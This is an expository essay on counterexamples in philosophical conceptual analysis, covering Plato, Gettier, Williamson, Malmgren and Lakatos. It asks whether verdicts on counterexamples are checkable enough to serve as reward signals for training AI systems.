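# Counterexamples as the checkable part of conceptual analysis

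## Definitions, counterexamples and the claim that refuting is easier to check

Conceptual analysis is the attempt to define a concept such as knowledge, lying or justice, usually by listing the conditions under which it applies. Philosophers test such a definition by looking for a counterexample, a possible case that the definition wrongly includes or wrongly excludes. The practice is at least as old as Plato. Many philosophers regard it as the essence of their subject, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts*.

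People who do conceptual analysis can often tell whether a counterexample succeeds long before they can tell what the right definition is. This difference has lately begun to interest AI researchers, whose training methods depend on telling good answers from bad ones. Philosophy rarely offers a way to do that for its large questions, but it may offer one for the smaller question of whether a particular case is a counterexample to a particular definition.

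### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A standard example of a definition is that a bachelor is an unmarried man. Being unmarried and being a man are each necessary conditions, because no one who fails either is a bachelor. Together they are sufficient, because anyone who meets both is a bachelor. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* gives the usual phrase for such conditions, "individually necessary, and jointly sufficient".

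Most words are harder to define. In *The Counterexample Game*, the philosopher Daniel Drucker and the linguist Kyle Mahowald (2026) had language models find counterexamples to definitions of twenty ordinary concepts and repair the definitions. One starting definition was that a game is "an activity done for fun". A model answered with a stressed professional poker player who takes no pleasure in the play, and all five human raters accepted the case. Poker is still a game, so fun is not necessary. Fun is not sufficient either, because people sunbathe for fun and sunbathing is not a game.

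A counterexample can be a merely possible case. Every bachelor alive is under three metres tall, but a definition that required this would still be wrong, because a taller bachelor is possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), a proper definition of knowledge must likewise hold in all possible cases, not only the actual ones. This is why philosophers use thought experiments. They describe an imagined case to elicit a verdict, which is a judgment about whether the concept applies.

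### The returned weapons

The best-known early counterexample is in the first book of Plato's *Republic*. Cephalus, a rich old man, says that money is chiefly useful because it lets a good man die without having cheated anyone or left a debt unpaid. Socrates takes from this a definition of justice as telling the truth and returning what one has received. He then supposes that a friend lends you weapons while sane, goes mad, and asks for them back. It would not be just to return them or to tell the whole truth to someone in that state.

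Cephalus concedes at once and leaves for a sacrifice, and his heir Polemarchus takes over the argument. Polemarchus proposes that justice is giving each person his due. He explains that friends are due good and enemies evil, then narrows "friends" to people who both seem good and are good. Socrates finds a problem with each version and ends by asking what else justice might be. Another guest, Thrasymachus, loses patience. He tells Socrates to stop refuting everyone else's answers and give one of his own, and accuses him of knowing that it is easier to ask questions than to answer them.

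Thrasymachus has a point when he complains that asking questions is easier than answering them. Socrates describes his counterexample, returning weapons to a friend who has gone mad, in one sentence, and Cephalus sees its force immediately. Plato needs most of the rest of a long book to give a good answer to what justice is, and readers still dispute it.

### Smith, Jones and the ten coins

The modern model of the method is Gettier's three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), which argues against the view that a person knows something when it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. Gettier quoted similar definitions from A. J. Ayer and Roderick Chisholm, two prominent philosophers of the day. The first two conditions are included because a person cannot know something that is false or that they do not believe. The justification condition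 excludes lucky guesses, such as that of a person who feels sure for no reason that a coin will land tails and turns out to be right.

Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But the president was wrong, and Smith himself will get the job. Smith also has ten coins in his own pocket, though he doesn't know it.

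So Smith's belief is true. He also has good evidence for it, granted Gettier's assumption that one can be justified in believing a falsehood and in drawing conclusions from it. But Smith does not seem to know it. His belief is true because of the coins in his own pocket, which he has never counted, while his evidence is all about the pocket of a man who will not get the job. All three conditions hold without knowledge, so they are not jointly sufficient for it. Philosophers now call any case of a justified belief that is true by luck a Gettier case.

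The definition lost its standing within a few years. In 1967 the philosopher Alvin Goldman published a replacement that dropped justification and required a causal connection between the belief and the fact. Many others tried to save the old definition by adding a fourth condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) now accept almost universally that the three conditions have counterexamples, and no replacement has won wide acceptance. The same entry calls the idea that everyone held the definition before 1963 "a bit of a convenient fiction", since the people who spelled it out were mostly its critics. The definition may have lost support faster than a view with more committed defenders would have.

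### What the asymmetry claim says

A definition of a concept C by conditions D claims that every possible x is C if and only if x meets D. The claim is false if even one possible x is C without meeting D, or meets D without being C. A list of cases that fit the definition, however long, does not prove the claim, because every other possible case remains open.

Aristotle had already explained in the *Topics*, his handbook of debate, why a definition is easier to refute than to establish. A single case can refute it, either because the term applies and the definition doesn't, or because the definition also applies to something else. Establishing a definition means covering every case. Karl Popper later built a philosophy of science on the same logical point. Pierre Duhem had in effect already replied to him by arguing that no test bears on one hypothesis in isolation.

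Aristotle went further and said that a definition is the easiest thing of all to demolish and the hardest to establish. He observed that a definition has many parts and that an opponent needs to refute only one of them, while a defender has to establish them all and also show that the definition captures the essence of the thing. That last requirement has a modern version. In every possible case, a triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, but having equal sides does not seem to consist in having equal angles. Someone who checked every possible case might therefore still not have the right definition.

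Mathematicians can use a proof to cover infinitely many cases in finitely many steps, but the proof has to start from fixed definitions. In conceptual analysis the definition itself is in dispute, and nobody has proved that any list of conditions defines knowledge.

One genuine counterexample is logically enough to refute a definition. People who say that refuting is easier than defining may mean that counterexamples are easy to find, that they take little work to confirm, or that different people will confirm the same ones. None of these claims follows from logic alone, and the evidence for each is different.

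Thrasymachus's complaint and Aristotle's remark about the many points of attack both concern how easy it is to find a counterexample. It is easy for a crude definition, such as "an activity done for fun", but may not be for a better one. Around 770, nearly twelve hundred years before Gettier's paper, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a Gettier case in which thirsty travellers see a mirage, walk to the spot, and by luck find water there under a rock. Peter of Mantua had another in the fourteenth century, and Bertrand Russell had one about someone who consults a stopped clock at the moment when it happens to be right. Ayer and Chisholm still published their definitions in the 1950s, with all these cases already in print. A counterexample can go unnoticed for a very long time, or be known without anyone seeing what it refutes. There are also fewer counterexamples to find as a definition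 gets closer to being correct.

Checking a counterexample takes less work than finding one, because the checker already has the case. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, uses sudoku as a standard example of this asymmetry in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Solving a puzzle takes a lot of trial and error, but checking a completed grid takes almost none. Gettier's case seems similar, since a reader can confirm that Smith meets each of the three conditions and judge whether he knows in a minute or two. There is no comparable way to confirm that a definition of knowledge is right. But the last step in checking Gettier's case is less reliable than checking a sudoku, because readers have no rules for deciding whether Smith knows and must rely on their own judgment, which can be quick and wrong.

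Epistemologists disagree about what knowledge is, but nearly all agree that it is not justified true belief. They can agree on this because accepting a refutation does not require them to agree on a theory of knowledge. A philosopher who thinks that knowledge needs a causal link to the fact and one who thinks that it needs a reliable way of forming beliefs will both say that Smith does not know, and neither has to give up their theory. If this case were typical, philosophers who share no theory would still agree on counterexamples.

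Counterexamples are not always easy to check. One chain in Drucker and Mahowald's study started from the definition that to accuse is to say someone did something wrong. The proposed counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three of five raters thought it worked. One thought the mother was making an accusation and the definition covered it correctly, and the last thought the definition was ambiguous. People can judge a case like that in seconds and still disagree. Across sixty such cases, pairs of raters gave the same verdict between 57% and 78% of the time, which Drucker and Mahowald describe as only fair to moderate agreement after allowing for chance. Those were new cases from a language model, and many were poor, whereas Gettier's coin case had already survived the scrutiny of professional philosophers. That difference is a reason not to treat Gettier's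 case, the most famous counterexample in philosophy, as typical.

### Why the asymmetry matters for training AI

Much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A judge is the person or model that sets the reward by deciding whether an answer is good. In self-play, a model trains against copies of itself, so each side faces a harder problem as the other improves.

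All of this needs a score that someone can produce easily and repeatedly. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in remarks that Willison (2025) reposted, says a model can practise a task when it can start afresh, make many attempts, and receive a reward for each. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training a model for a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of the check closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked by degree. An answer key can make laborious checking trivial, as it does for competition mathematics.

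The record of current models fits this picture fairly well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that where progress is easy to verify, AI agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the same agents as significantly weaker on problems that call for strategic judgment. METR tested judgment again in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One task was to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models have been improving at conceptual reasoning, however. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests for reasoning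 about questions that neither experiment nor proof can settle. Scores had climbed steadily since late 2024, and the best model in August 2026 scored 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of about 91.

Philosophy has no answer key for marking a proposed definition of knowledge, so it is not obvious what to reward. Cooper and colleagues have experts rate arguments against a position, which avoids having to decide whether the position is true. Counterexamples look like an even easier kind of argument to judge. One model could propose a definition, another could look for a counterexample, and a judge would only have to decide whether the counterexample works.

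This plan depends on counterexamples being easy to check and on people agreeing about which ones succeed. It hardly matters whether they are easy to find. Difficulty would even help, since training on a reward works well for tasks that are hard to do and easy to check. Agreement about what counts as a good solution comes first on Wei's list, and five careful readers could not reach it on the example of a carton of milk.

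## What has to be true for a counterexample to work

The two raters who did not accept the milk-carton case had different complaints. This can easily happen because a counterexample depends on several claims, and someone who rejects it may be objecting to any of them.

Gettier's coins case is a good one to take apart, since nearly every epistemologist accepts it. It refutes the definition of knowledge as justified true belief only if five things are true:

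1. The case is possible.
2. As described, it meets every condition of the definition. Smith believes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, the belief is true, and he is justified in holding it.
3. The concept does not apply. Smith does not know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.
4. "Justified" and "know" have the same sense when readers judge Smith as they have in the definition.
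5. The definition allows no exceptions.

To show that a definition is too narrow, a case has to fail one of the definition's conditions while the concept still applies. A poker player who takes no pleasure in the play is still playing a game, so a definition of games that requires pleasure is too narrow.

Nobody doubts that the coins case is possible. The philosopher Anna-Sara Malmgren points out in *Rationalism and the Content of Intuitive Judgements* (2011) that people could easily stage a real Gettier case, and a verdict on it would count for at least as much as one on an imagined case. The possibility of some other cases is open to debate, such as the stories about magic spells and people who split in two mentioned in a Harvard seminar handout, *Intuitions as Garden-Variety Counterfactual Judgments* (2007).

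Readers can check the truth and belief conditions just by reading the story, because Gettier tells them what Smith believes and which facts make it true. He also tells them that Smith is justified, but that is his judgment about the story, and a reader could dispute it. Alexander Geddes, in *Judgments about Thought Experiments*, mentions a referee who disputed the justification in another Gettier case. In that case, Smith has always seen Jones drive a Ford, and he concludes that someone in his office owns a Ford. Someone does, but it is Brown, and Jones's car is rented. The referee doubted that Smith had enough evidence, and Geddes replied that one can simply give him more. The same can be done in the coins case if the president's word seems too weak, though in both cases someone still has to judge how much evidence is enough.

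It is easy to forget that a counterexample must use a word in the same sense as the definition, because the word looks the same in both. Cohen and Comesaña (2013) discuss Timothy Williamson's view of justification, on which Gettier cases cannot arise. If "justified" had that sense in the definition, Smith's belief would not be justified, and the answer to the question in Gettier's title would be yes. Gettier's case works against people who meant something weaker by the word, such as having good evidence.

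A counterexample refutes a claim only if the claim allows no exceptions. "Dogs have four legs" is true even though some dogs have three, because people who say it are not talking about every dog. Similarly, someone who offered justified true belief as a rule of thumb for spotting knowledge could agree with Gettier that Smith has a justified true belief without knowledge, and keep using the rule.

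### Williamson's reconstruction

Williamson put Gettier's argument into logical form in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007). The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logical Structure of the Method of Cases* uses three abbreviations. K(x, p) means that a person x knows a proposition p, JTB(x, p) means that x has a justified true belief that p, and GC(x, p) means that x stands to p as Smith stands to his belief in Gettier's text. According to the Harvard handout, one gets GC by telling the story in terms that don't beg the question and then replacing the names and the proposition Smith believes with variables.

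The remaining symbols are standard. ◊ means "it is possible that" and □ means "it is necessary that". ∃x means "there is some x" and ∀x means "for every x". The signs & and ¬ mean "and" and "not". A ⊃ B means that A is not true without B, and A ≡ B means that A and B are true or false together. A □→ B is a counterfactual conditional, meaning that if A were true, B would be true. The argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

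- Possibility premise: ◊∃x∃p GC(x, p). It is possible for someone to stand to some proposition as Smith does in the story.
- Verdict premise: ∃x∃p GC(x, p) □→ ∀x∀p (GC(x, p) ⊃ (¬K(x, p) & JTB(x, p))). If someone did, then anyone who did would have a justified true belief without knowledge.
- Conclusion: ◊∃x∃p (JTB(x, p) & ¬K(x, p)). It is possible to have a justified true belief without knowledge.

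The definition was □∀x∀p (K(x, p) ≡ JTB(x, p)), which the conclusion contradicts.

We can see why the conclusion follows by treating a counterfactual as a claim about the closest possible situations in which its "if" part is true. The possibility premise guarantees that such situations exist. In each, someone is in Smith's position, and by the verdict premise that person has a justified true belief but lacks knowledge.

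The verdict premise mentions GC twice for a reason, which the handout explains with the sentence "If an animal escaped from the zoo, it would be a monkey." That might well be true of a zoo with a badly built monkey house. But a shorter formula that applied the conditional to each animal in turn would imply that if Fred the elephant had escaped, Fred would have been a monkey.

Four of the five requirements appear in the symbols. One premise is that the case is possible, and the verdict premise is that Smith meets the conditions but does not know. The □∀x∀p at the front of the definition rules out exceptions. The requirement of a single sense doesn't appear anywhere. Writing "JTB" in both the premise and the definition assumes that it means the same in both, and if it doesn't, checking the proof won't reveal the mistake.

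### Filling in the story

A simpler verdict premise would be □∀x∀p (GC(x, p) ⊃ (JTB(x, p) & ¬K(x, p))), which means that, necessarily, anyone in Smith's position has a justified true belief without knowledge. Many philosophers would have said that Gettier showed this. Williamson objects that it is false, because Gettier's text leaves so much out.

Suppose that the company's accountant knows that Smith will be hired and has seen what is in his pocket. She tells Smith that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, without saying who he is. Smith then knows this from her testimony, and every sentence of Gettier's story is still true. Or suppose Smith has learned that the president tells every applicant that somebody else will be hired. Then he is not justified in believing that Jones will get the job, so his belief about the coins is not justified either. Philosophers call these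 ways of filling in the story deviant. Malmgren gives similar examples for the Ford story, in which Smith either has independent testimony or has good reason to think he hallucinates Fords.

Gettier could not have listed every interfering fact, and Williamson thinks that any list people drew up would probably be incomplete. A better option is a general clause stipulating that Smith is justified, and that if he knows, he knows only through the facts in the story. This excludes the accountant without saying whether Smith knows. But Gettier's text has no such clause and convinced people anyway, so they weren't judging that every possible way of filling in the story works.

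Some thought experiments have no such gaps. One targets a crude form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified exactly when a reliable process produced it. It describes people whose mental lives have always been just like ours, but whom a demon deceives about the world. Their beliefs seem justified, although the process that produced them is unreliable. Nobody can add evidence to the story that these people have and we lack, because the description already covers their whole mental lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the "necessarily" premise holds here.

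Williamson's counterfactual rules out the accountant because it covers only nearby possibilities, and if someone were in Smith's position, there would ordinarily be no such accountant. But it can fail when an unintended way of filling in the story's details is actual or nearly so. Malmgren imagines finding out that her own uncle Smith fits the text of the Ford story exactly, but has good reason to distrust his eyes and his memory. The counterfactual would then be false, since a real person would fit the story without having a justified belief. Yet no one would take back the verdict on Gettier's story after hearing about the uncle, because they would say Gettier didn't mean that kind of case.

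Williamson answers that they ought to take it back, and that philosophers don't like admitting mistakes. He adds that a counterexample that fails by such an accident is easy to repair. He is right about that, but Malmgren raises an objection to the rest of his answer that seems hard to answer. If stubbornness explains why people ignore the uncle, it could equally explain why they ignore the accountant, and the "necessarily" premise would be a candidate again.

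Putting "possibly" in front of the whole counterfactual would keep the uncle from causing a problem. Williamson rejected this because the argument would then need a principle from S5, a system of modal logic in which whatever is possible is necessarily possible. He did not want to assume that everyone who follows Gettier's argument accepts S5.

### A fiction or a bare possibility

Jonathan Ichikawa and Benjamin Jarvis, in *Thought-experiment intuitions and truth in fiction* (2009), want to keep the verdict as a necessary truth. They start from the fact that more is true in a story than its author writes down. Shakespeare never mentions that Hamlet needs to go to the bathroom, but readers take it for granted. In the same way, it is true in Gettier's story that Smith has no helpful accountant. A reader grasps the whole story, explicit and implicit, and thinks "things could be like that". Let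 g be the proposition that things are like that. The argument becomes:

- ◊g
- □(g ⊃ ∃x∃p (JTB(x, p) & ¬K(x, p)))
- Therefore ◊∃x∃p (JTB(x, p) & ¬K(x, p))

Deviant fillings no longer undermine the counterexample, because they belong to different stories. People react to them with roughly "that's not the story I was told", which also fits the proposal.

But people don't read thought experiments quite as they read fiction. Malmgren observes that a reader who imagines water boiling at 67°C in Hamlet's world has misread the play, whereas readers may imagine any boiling point in Smith's office. What readers may add to a thought experiment also depends on the theory under test. Smith's case tests a theory of knowledge, so they may not give him a second source of knowledge, but they may suppose that killing him would start a riot in which fifty people die. In a trolley case, which asks whether one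 may push a man off a bridge onto a track to save several others, adding such a riot would ruin the example, but readers may suppose the man knows anything at all. What readers may add to ordinary fiction doesn't depend on a theory in this way. Ichikawa and Jarvis could reply that a thought experiment's author silently rules out whatever would spoil it. But then the author's intention determines what readers may add, and somebody has to spell out what it excludes.

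The formula also has a logical gap, because it requires only that someone in the story has justified true belief without knowledge. It would be true if Smith knew about the coins and the receptionist had the lucky belief, which is not what anyone judges on reading Gettier. Dohrn (2016), in *Fiction and thought experiment*, also challenges the claim that things could be like that. The objection is that nothing guarantees that a fiction is coherent, so a reader who relies on everything implicit in a story may be relying on something impossible.

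Malmgren's own proposal is much simpler. The verdict is that someone could be placed as Smith is and have a justified true belief without knowledge:

◊∃x∃p (GC(x, p) & JTB(x, p) & ¬K(x, p))

The conclusion follows immediately. The accountant and the uncle don't matter, because one good way of filling in the case is enough, even if there are also bad ones.

The difficulty appears when two people disagree. Geddes imagines someone who reads the Ford story and mistakenly says that Smith neither knows nor has a justified true belief. But if verdicts are claims about what is possible, this reader is claiming only that someone in Smith's position could lack both, and the deviant fillings show that this is true. This reader and one who gives the correct verdict would both be right, and would not contradict each other. The same goes for a reader of the coins case who insists that Smith does know,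 since the accountant makes that possible too. Malmgren could restrict her account to successful thought experiments, as she does at the outset, but Geddes finds it implausible that two such similar sentences should express such different kinds of claim.

Geddes keeps Williamson's counterfactual but adds the word "normally", so a verdict is about what would normally hold if someone were in the case. An uncle who hallucinates Fords is not a normal instance. This restores the disagreement between the two readers and lets everyone ignore the uncle. But it requires readers to have a sense of what is normal for a given story, which is likely to be hard to write down as a rule.

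Malmgren's version is enough for the narrow question of whether Gettier refuted the definition, so a defender who says "but Smith might have had other evidence" has not defended the definition. Malmgren's version is too weak for comparing two judges' answers, and something like Geddes's version is better for that, because "could a person in this position fail to know?" is a weaker question than "does Smith know?" and the same careful judge can answer the two differently.

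### Whether the verdict rests on intuition

All of these accounts concern what the verdict means, not what entitles anyone to it. A traditional answer to the second question is that people have a rational intuition that Smith does not know, meaning a special kind of insight that does not depend on experience. Critics have long found this mysterious. In *Armchair philosophy, metaphysical modality and counterfactual thinking* (2005), Williamson argues that the verdict uses an ordinary ability. People constantly judge what would have happened if things had been different, such as whether a rock would have hit them had it fallen five seconds later, and on his view they judge Smith's case the same way.

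The Harvard handout has a good reply. Someone who doubts that people know anything about God will not be reassured to hear that "if God existed, God would be merciful" is an ordinary counterfactual. And a sceptic about moral judgment will be just as worried when a person watches a real act and thinks "that was wrong", which involves no counterfactual. Most of the difficulty lies in applying the concept, whether the case is real or imagined.

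In a 2012 book, Herman Cappelen denied that philosophers rely on intuitions as evidence at all. He listed marks that other writers ascribe to intuitions, which are supposed to seem true, need no inference, rest only on a grasp of the concept, and persist despite contrary evidence. He then searched well-known philosophical texts for verdicts with these marks, found none, and concluded that there are no intuitions. Max Deutsch, another sceptic, holds that philosophers argue for their verdicts and that the arguments are what count. Gettier's paper gives the sceptics some support. Right after declaring it clear that Smith does not know, Gettier gives a reason. The coins in Smith's own pocket make the belief true, but Smith bases it on a count of the coins in Jones's.

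Malmgren (2013), reviewing Cappelen's *Philosophy Without Intuitions*, objected that the marks on his list come from disputed theories about what intuitions are. She argued that the only uncontroversial thing about intuitions is that philosophers test theories against them, and that Cappelen had no test for whether anything is used that way. His search might show that the leading theories describe intuitions wrongly. She also could not see why giving an argument for a claim should count against its simply seeming true.

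Gettier's reason doesn't settle the matter either, because it supports the verdict only if we add a general principle, perhaps that a person doesn't know something if what makes it true is different from what they base it on. That principle is wrong as it stands. People know that the sun will rise tomorrow because they have seen it rise before, but what makes it true is tomorrow's sunrise. A better principle may exist, but philosophers have been looking for one since 1963 and are still surer of the verdict on Smith than of any principle that would explain it, so the argument for the verdict seems less certain than the verdict itself.

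Malmgren's 2011 paper suggests a middle position, that a judgment can rest on reasons without being the conclusion of an argument. When she tells a student, Anna, to take her feet off the table, her reason applies to other students too, and if she then lets Balder keep his feet up, she owes an explanation. She thinks verdicts on cases work the same way. The facts in Gettier's story are the reader's reasons for denying that Smith knows, and a reader who relies on them should give the same verdict on any case that is similar in the relevant ways.

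### Which steps a machine could check

"Machine" here means a program that follows fixed rules, like one that checks a sudoku grid. A language model's answer, such as "Smith doesn't know", is itself a verdict, and someone has to decide whether to trust it.

| Requirement | What a program could check | What needs a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The case is possible | Whether the stated facts contradict one another | Whether a consistent description is really possible |
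| It meets the conditions | Whether the story states that Smith believes it and that it is true | Whether Smith is justified |
| The concept does not apply | Whether the story avoids stating the answer | Whether Smith knows |
| The words keep one sense | Whether the same words recur | Whether they mean the same |
| The definition allows no exceptions | Whether the definition has the form "always, if and only if" | Nothing, if the rules require that form |

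A proof checker can also confirm that the premises entail the conclusion and that the conclusion contradicts the definition, once someone has translated them into symbols.

An author can move work from the right-hand column to the middle one by stipulation. If the story includes the sentence "Smith is justified in believing this", a program can find it there. But someone still has to judge whether the story is possible. A philosopher who thinks that nobody can be justified in a belief inferred from a falsehood will say it isn't, so the dispute about justification becomes a dispute about possibility. An author can't also stipulate that Smith does not know, because that would assume what the story was supposed to show.

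A program can also test whether a judge is consistent. On Malmgren's account, a reader who denies that Smith knows should still deny it after learning that Smith has two sons or dislikes cabbage, or if the story is about Brown instead. Once someone had decided which details are irrelevant, a program could produce hundreds of such variants and count how often the judge's answer changes. Frequent changes would show that the judge is careless, but a judge who makes the same mistake every time would pass.

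## How a definition can be saved from a counterexample

A single case can refute a scientific theory, just as it can refute a definition. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan shows that they aren't. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper concluded that scientists can falsify a theory but never verify it.

But a report of a black swan may be wrong. The bird might be covered in soot, or might not be a swan. The physicist Pierre Duhem made a more thorough version of this point in 1906, arguing that physicists can't derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone, because they also need auxiliary assumptions, such as how their instruments work. Mizrahi, in *Don't Believe the Hype*, gives the example of Copernicus, whose opponents said that if the earth moved around the sun, the stars would seem to shift over the year. Nobody saw a shift,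 but the opponents had wrongly assumed that the stars were close enough for the naked eye to detect it. Astronomers first measured the shift in 1838, with good telescopes.

If T is the theory, A the auxiliary assumptions and P the prediction, the argument is:

- If T and A are both true, then P is true.
- P is false.
- Therefore T is false or A is false.

W. V. Quine extended the point in 1951 from physics to everything people believe, including logic and statements that seem true by definition. He held that people can keep any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs. Popper knew that scientists could evade refutation this way, and he proposed that they accept a new auxiliary assumption only if it makes the theory easier to test. The rule is sensible, but breaking it isn't a logical mistake.

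Mizrahi applies Duhem's argument to Gettier. If knowledge is justified true belief, and people's verdicts are a good guide to what knowledge is, then people should say that Smith, the man in Gettier's case, knows. They say that he doesn't, so either the definition is wrong or their verdicts are a poor guide. Mizrahi concludes that even genuine counterexamples can't refute a theory. That conclusion is too strong, because a genuine counterexample is a case that the definition gets wrong. But logic alone can't establish that a case is genuine, and a defender of the definition can deny any of the assumptions needed to show that it is.

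### Five ways out

A defender can deny that the case is possible. Suppose someone defines pain as a certain kind of brain process. Critics describe zombies, beings physically identical to us who feel nothing and so have the process without the pain. The defender can answer that zombies are imaginable but impossible, like water that isn't H2O. This answer is respectable if there is some reason to believe it besides wanting to keep the definition. *Must Hypothetical Counterexamples Be Possible?* argues that there is no theoretical reason to insist on possible cases. But a definition meant to hold in every possible case need not hold in impossible ones.

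A second option is to redescribe the case. Suppose lying is defined as saying something you believe to be false in order to deceive your hearer. A student caught cheating tells the dean "I didn't cheat", though each knows that the other knows the truth. The student seems to be lying without trying to deceive anyone. A defender of the definition might say that the student hopes to mislead whoever reads the file later. The critic can then add that there is no file, and the defender has to identify someone else the student hopes to deceive or give up this defense.

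A defender can also deny the verdict about the case. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, discusses Gilbert Ryle's view that a morally neutral act, such as scratching one's head, is neither voluntary nor involuntary. If Ryle was right, such acts are counterexamples to any definition that counts everything people do by choice as voluntary. Paul Grice replied that people seldom call an act voluntary unless something about it is suspect, so the word sounds odd here even though it applies. Similarly, the remark that the pilot was sober today sounds odd even though it is usually true.

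A definition's defender is sometimes obviously right to say that a counterexample uses a word in a different sense. "Everyone knew the ship was unsinkable, and then it sank" looks like a counterexample to the rule that nobody can know a falsehood. Few philosophers give up the rule, because the speaker seems to mean only that everyone was sure.

Finally, one can restrict the definition. Smith inferred his belief about the coins from the falsehood that Jones would get the job, so an obvious repair is to add that knowledge must not rest on a falsehood. In Ted Warfield's counterexample to this repair, a speaker counts 53 people in the room and concludes that 100 handouts will be enough, but there are actually 52 people. The speaker seems to know that there are enough handouts despite reasoning from a false number, so the repaired definition excludes a case it should include.

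A milder restriction is to allow exceptions. David Hume held that every simple idea is a copy of an earlier impression, but he also pointed out that someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could probably imagine the missing shade. He thought the case too peculiar to justify changing the principle. Allowing exceptions works for a generalisation about the human mind, but not for a strict definition.

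### Polyhedra

Mathematicians make these moves too. *Proofs and Refutations*, by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, first published in 1963–64, is a classroom argument about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The class discusses Euler's claim that the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is always 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

The teacher's proof treats the polyhedron as a hollow rubber shell. Cutting out one face and stretching the rest flat should leave a total of 1. Diagonals are then drawn until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. Removing the triangles one at a time from the outside also leaves the total unchanged, until a single triangle is left with a total of 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

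A pupil then describes a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which the total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another pupil calls this a monster and redefines "polyhedron" to exclude the hollow cube. Lakatos called this move monster-barring, and it amounts to a claim about what the word means. Another solid has twelve star-shaped faces and a total of 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. Redescribing it as having sixty triangular faces saves the formula, because the total becomes 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. More cautious pupils restrict the claim to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. This is safe, but it excludes many solids that fit the formula, such as an L-shaped block (12 − 18 + 8 = 2).

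Lakatos preferred what he called lemma-incorporation, which means finding the step of the proof that fails and making it a condition of the theorem. A picture frame has a total of 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. If you cut out one of its faces, you can't stretch the rest flat, because there is a hole through the middle. So the theorem should cover only solids that can be stretched flat after losing a face. This condition excludes the frame and the hollow cube because the proof fails for them, and it keeps the L-shaped block. A small cube stuck to the middle of a larger cube's face has a total of 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. It can be stretched flat after losing a face, but one of its faces is a ring, which a single diagonal doesn't cut in two, so the theorem needs a second condition that a diagonal always cuts a face in two.

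People trying to define knowledge have no proof to consult. They can guess why Smith doesn't know, and the guess that he relied on a falsehood was a good one, but they can test it only against more cases. So their repairs are more likely to fit only the counterexample that prompted them.

### When a simple definition outweighs a verdict

Weatherson noticed that ethicists and epistemologists treat counterexamples very differently. Utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, seems to imply that it is sometimes right to punish an innocent person. Most people find this wrong, but ethicists don't immediately reject the theory because of it. Epistemologists abandon definitions of knowledge over much weaker counterexamples. Weatherson thinks that it is usually the epistemologists who are mistaken, and that it is possible, though perhaps not likely,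 that knowledge is justified true belief after all.

His argument uses four tests. A good theory conflicts with few verdicts about cases, and with very few strong ones. It has no unacceptable general consequences. It picks out a theoretically important category in theoretically important terms, and it is simple. The theory that knowledge is justified true belief does badly on the first test but may do better than its rivals on the other three. There are precedents for letting a theory override verdicts about cases. People once classed whales as fish and would have rejected a definition that excluded them, but living in water turned out not to be the most important thing that most fish have in common.

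One objection is that a person who says Smith knows has changed the meaning of "know". Weatherson replies that the ancients who said "whales are fish" were saying something false, not using "fish" correctly in a sense of their own. On his view, a word means whatever category best combines fit with how people use the word and naturalness, which is roughly how far the category marks a real division among things. He takes the long failure to define knowledge as evidence that no natural category fits people's use of "know" closely. If so, justified true belief might still be the best candidate. But the failure could equally mean that knowledge has no short definition.

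Peter Klein gave Weatherson a better objection. A belief's justification and its truth are connected in some cases and coincide by chance in others. If "justified true belief" merely lumps these cases together, it isn't a natural category, and defining knowledge this way loses its main advantage. Weatherson found this argument at least initially compelling, and said philosophers ought to use counterexamples this way.

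Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, gives a more exact version. Smith is justified in believing that Jones will get the job, which is false. Assume that anyone justified in believing a statement is also justified in believing any "or" statement that includes it. Suppose the president owns 412 books. Then Smith is justified in believing "Jones will get the job or the president owns 412 books", which is true because its second half is true. If he believes it, he knows it according to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. The same reasoning applies to every other truth. In Williamson's simplified models, the things a person knows by this definition are exactly the statements of the form "A or B" where A is true and the person justifiably believes B. (An ordinary justified true belief P counts because it is equivalent to "P or P".) It would be strange if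 a word as common as "know" meant that.

### Rules of thumb and overfitting

Williamson agrees with Weatherson that philosophers trust verdicts too much. His book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024) traces many verdicts to heuristics, quick rules of thumb that usually work. In a draft of its first chapter, *Heuristics* (2023), he warns of "fool's counterexamples", which seem genuine but are not.

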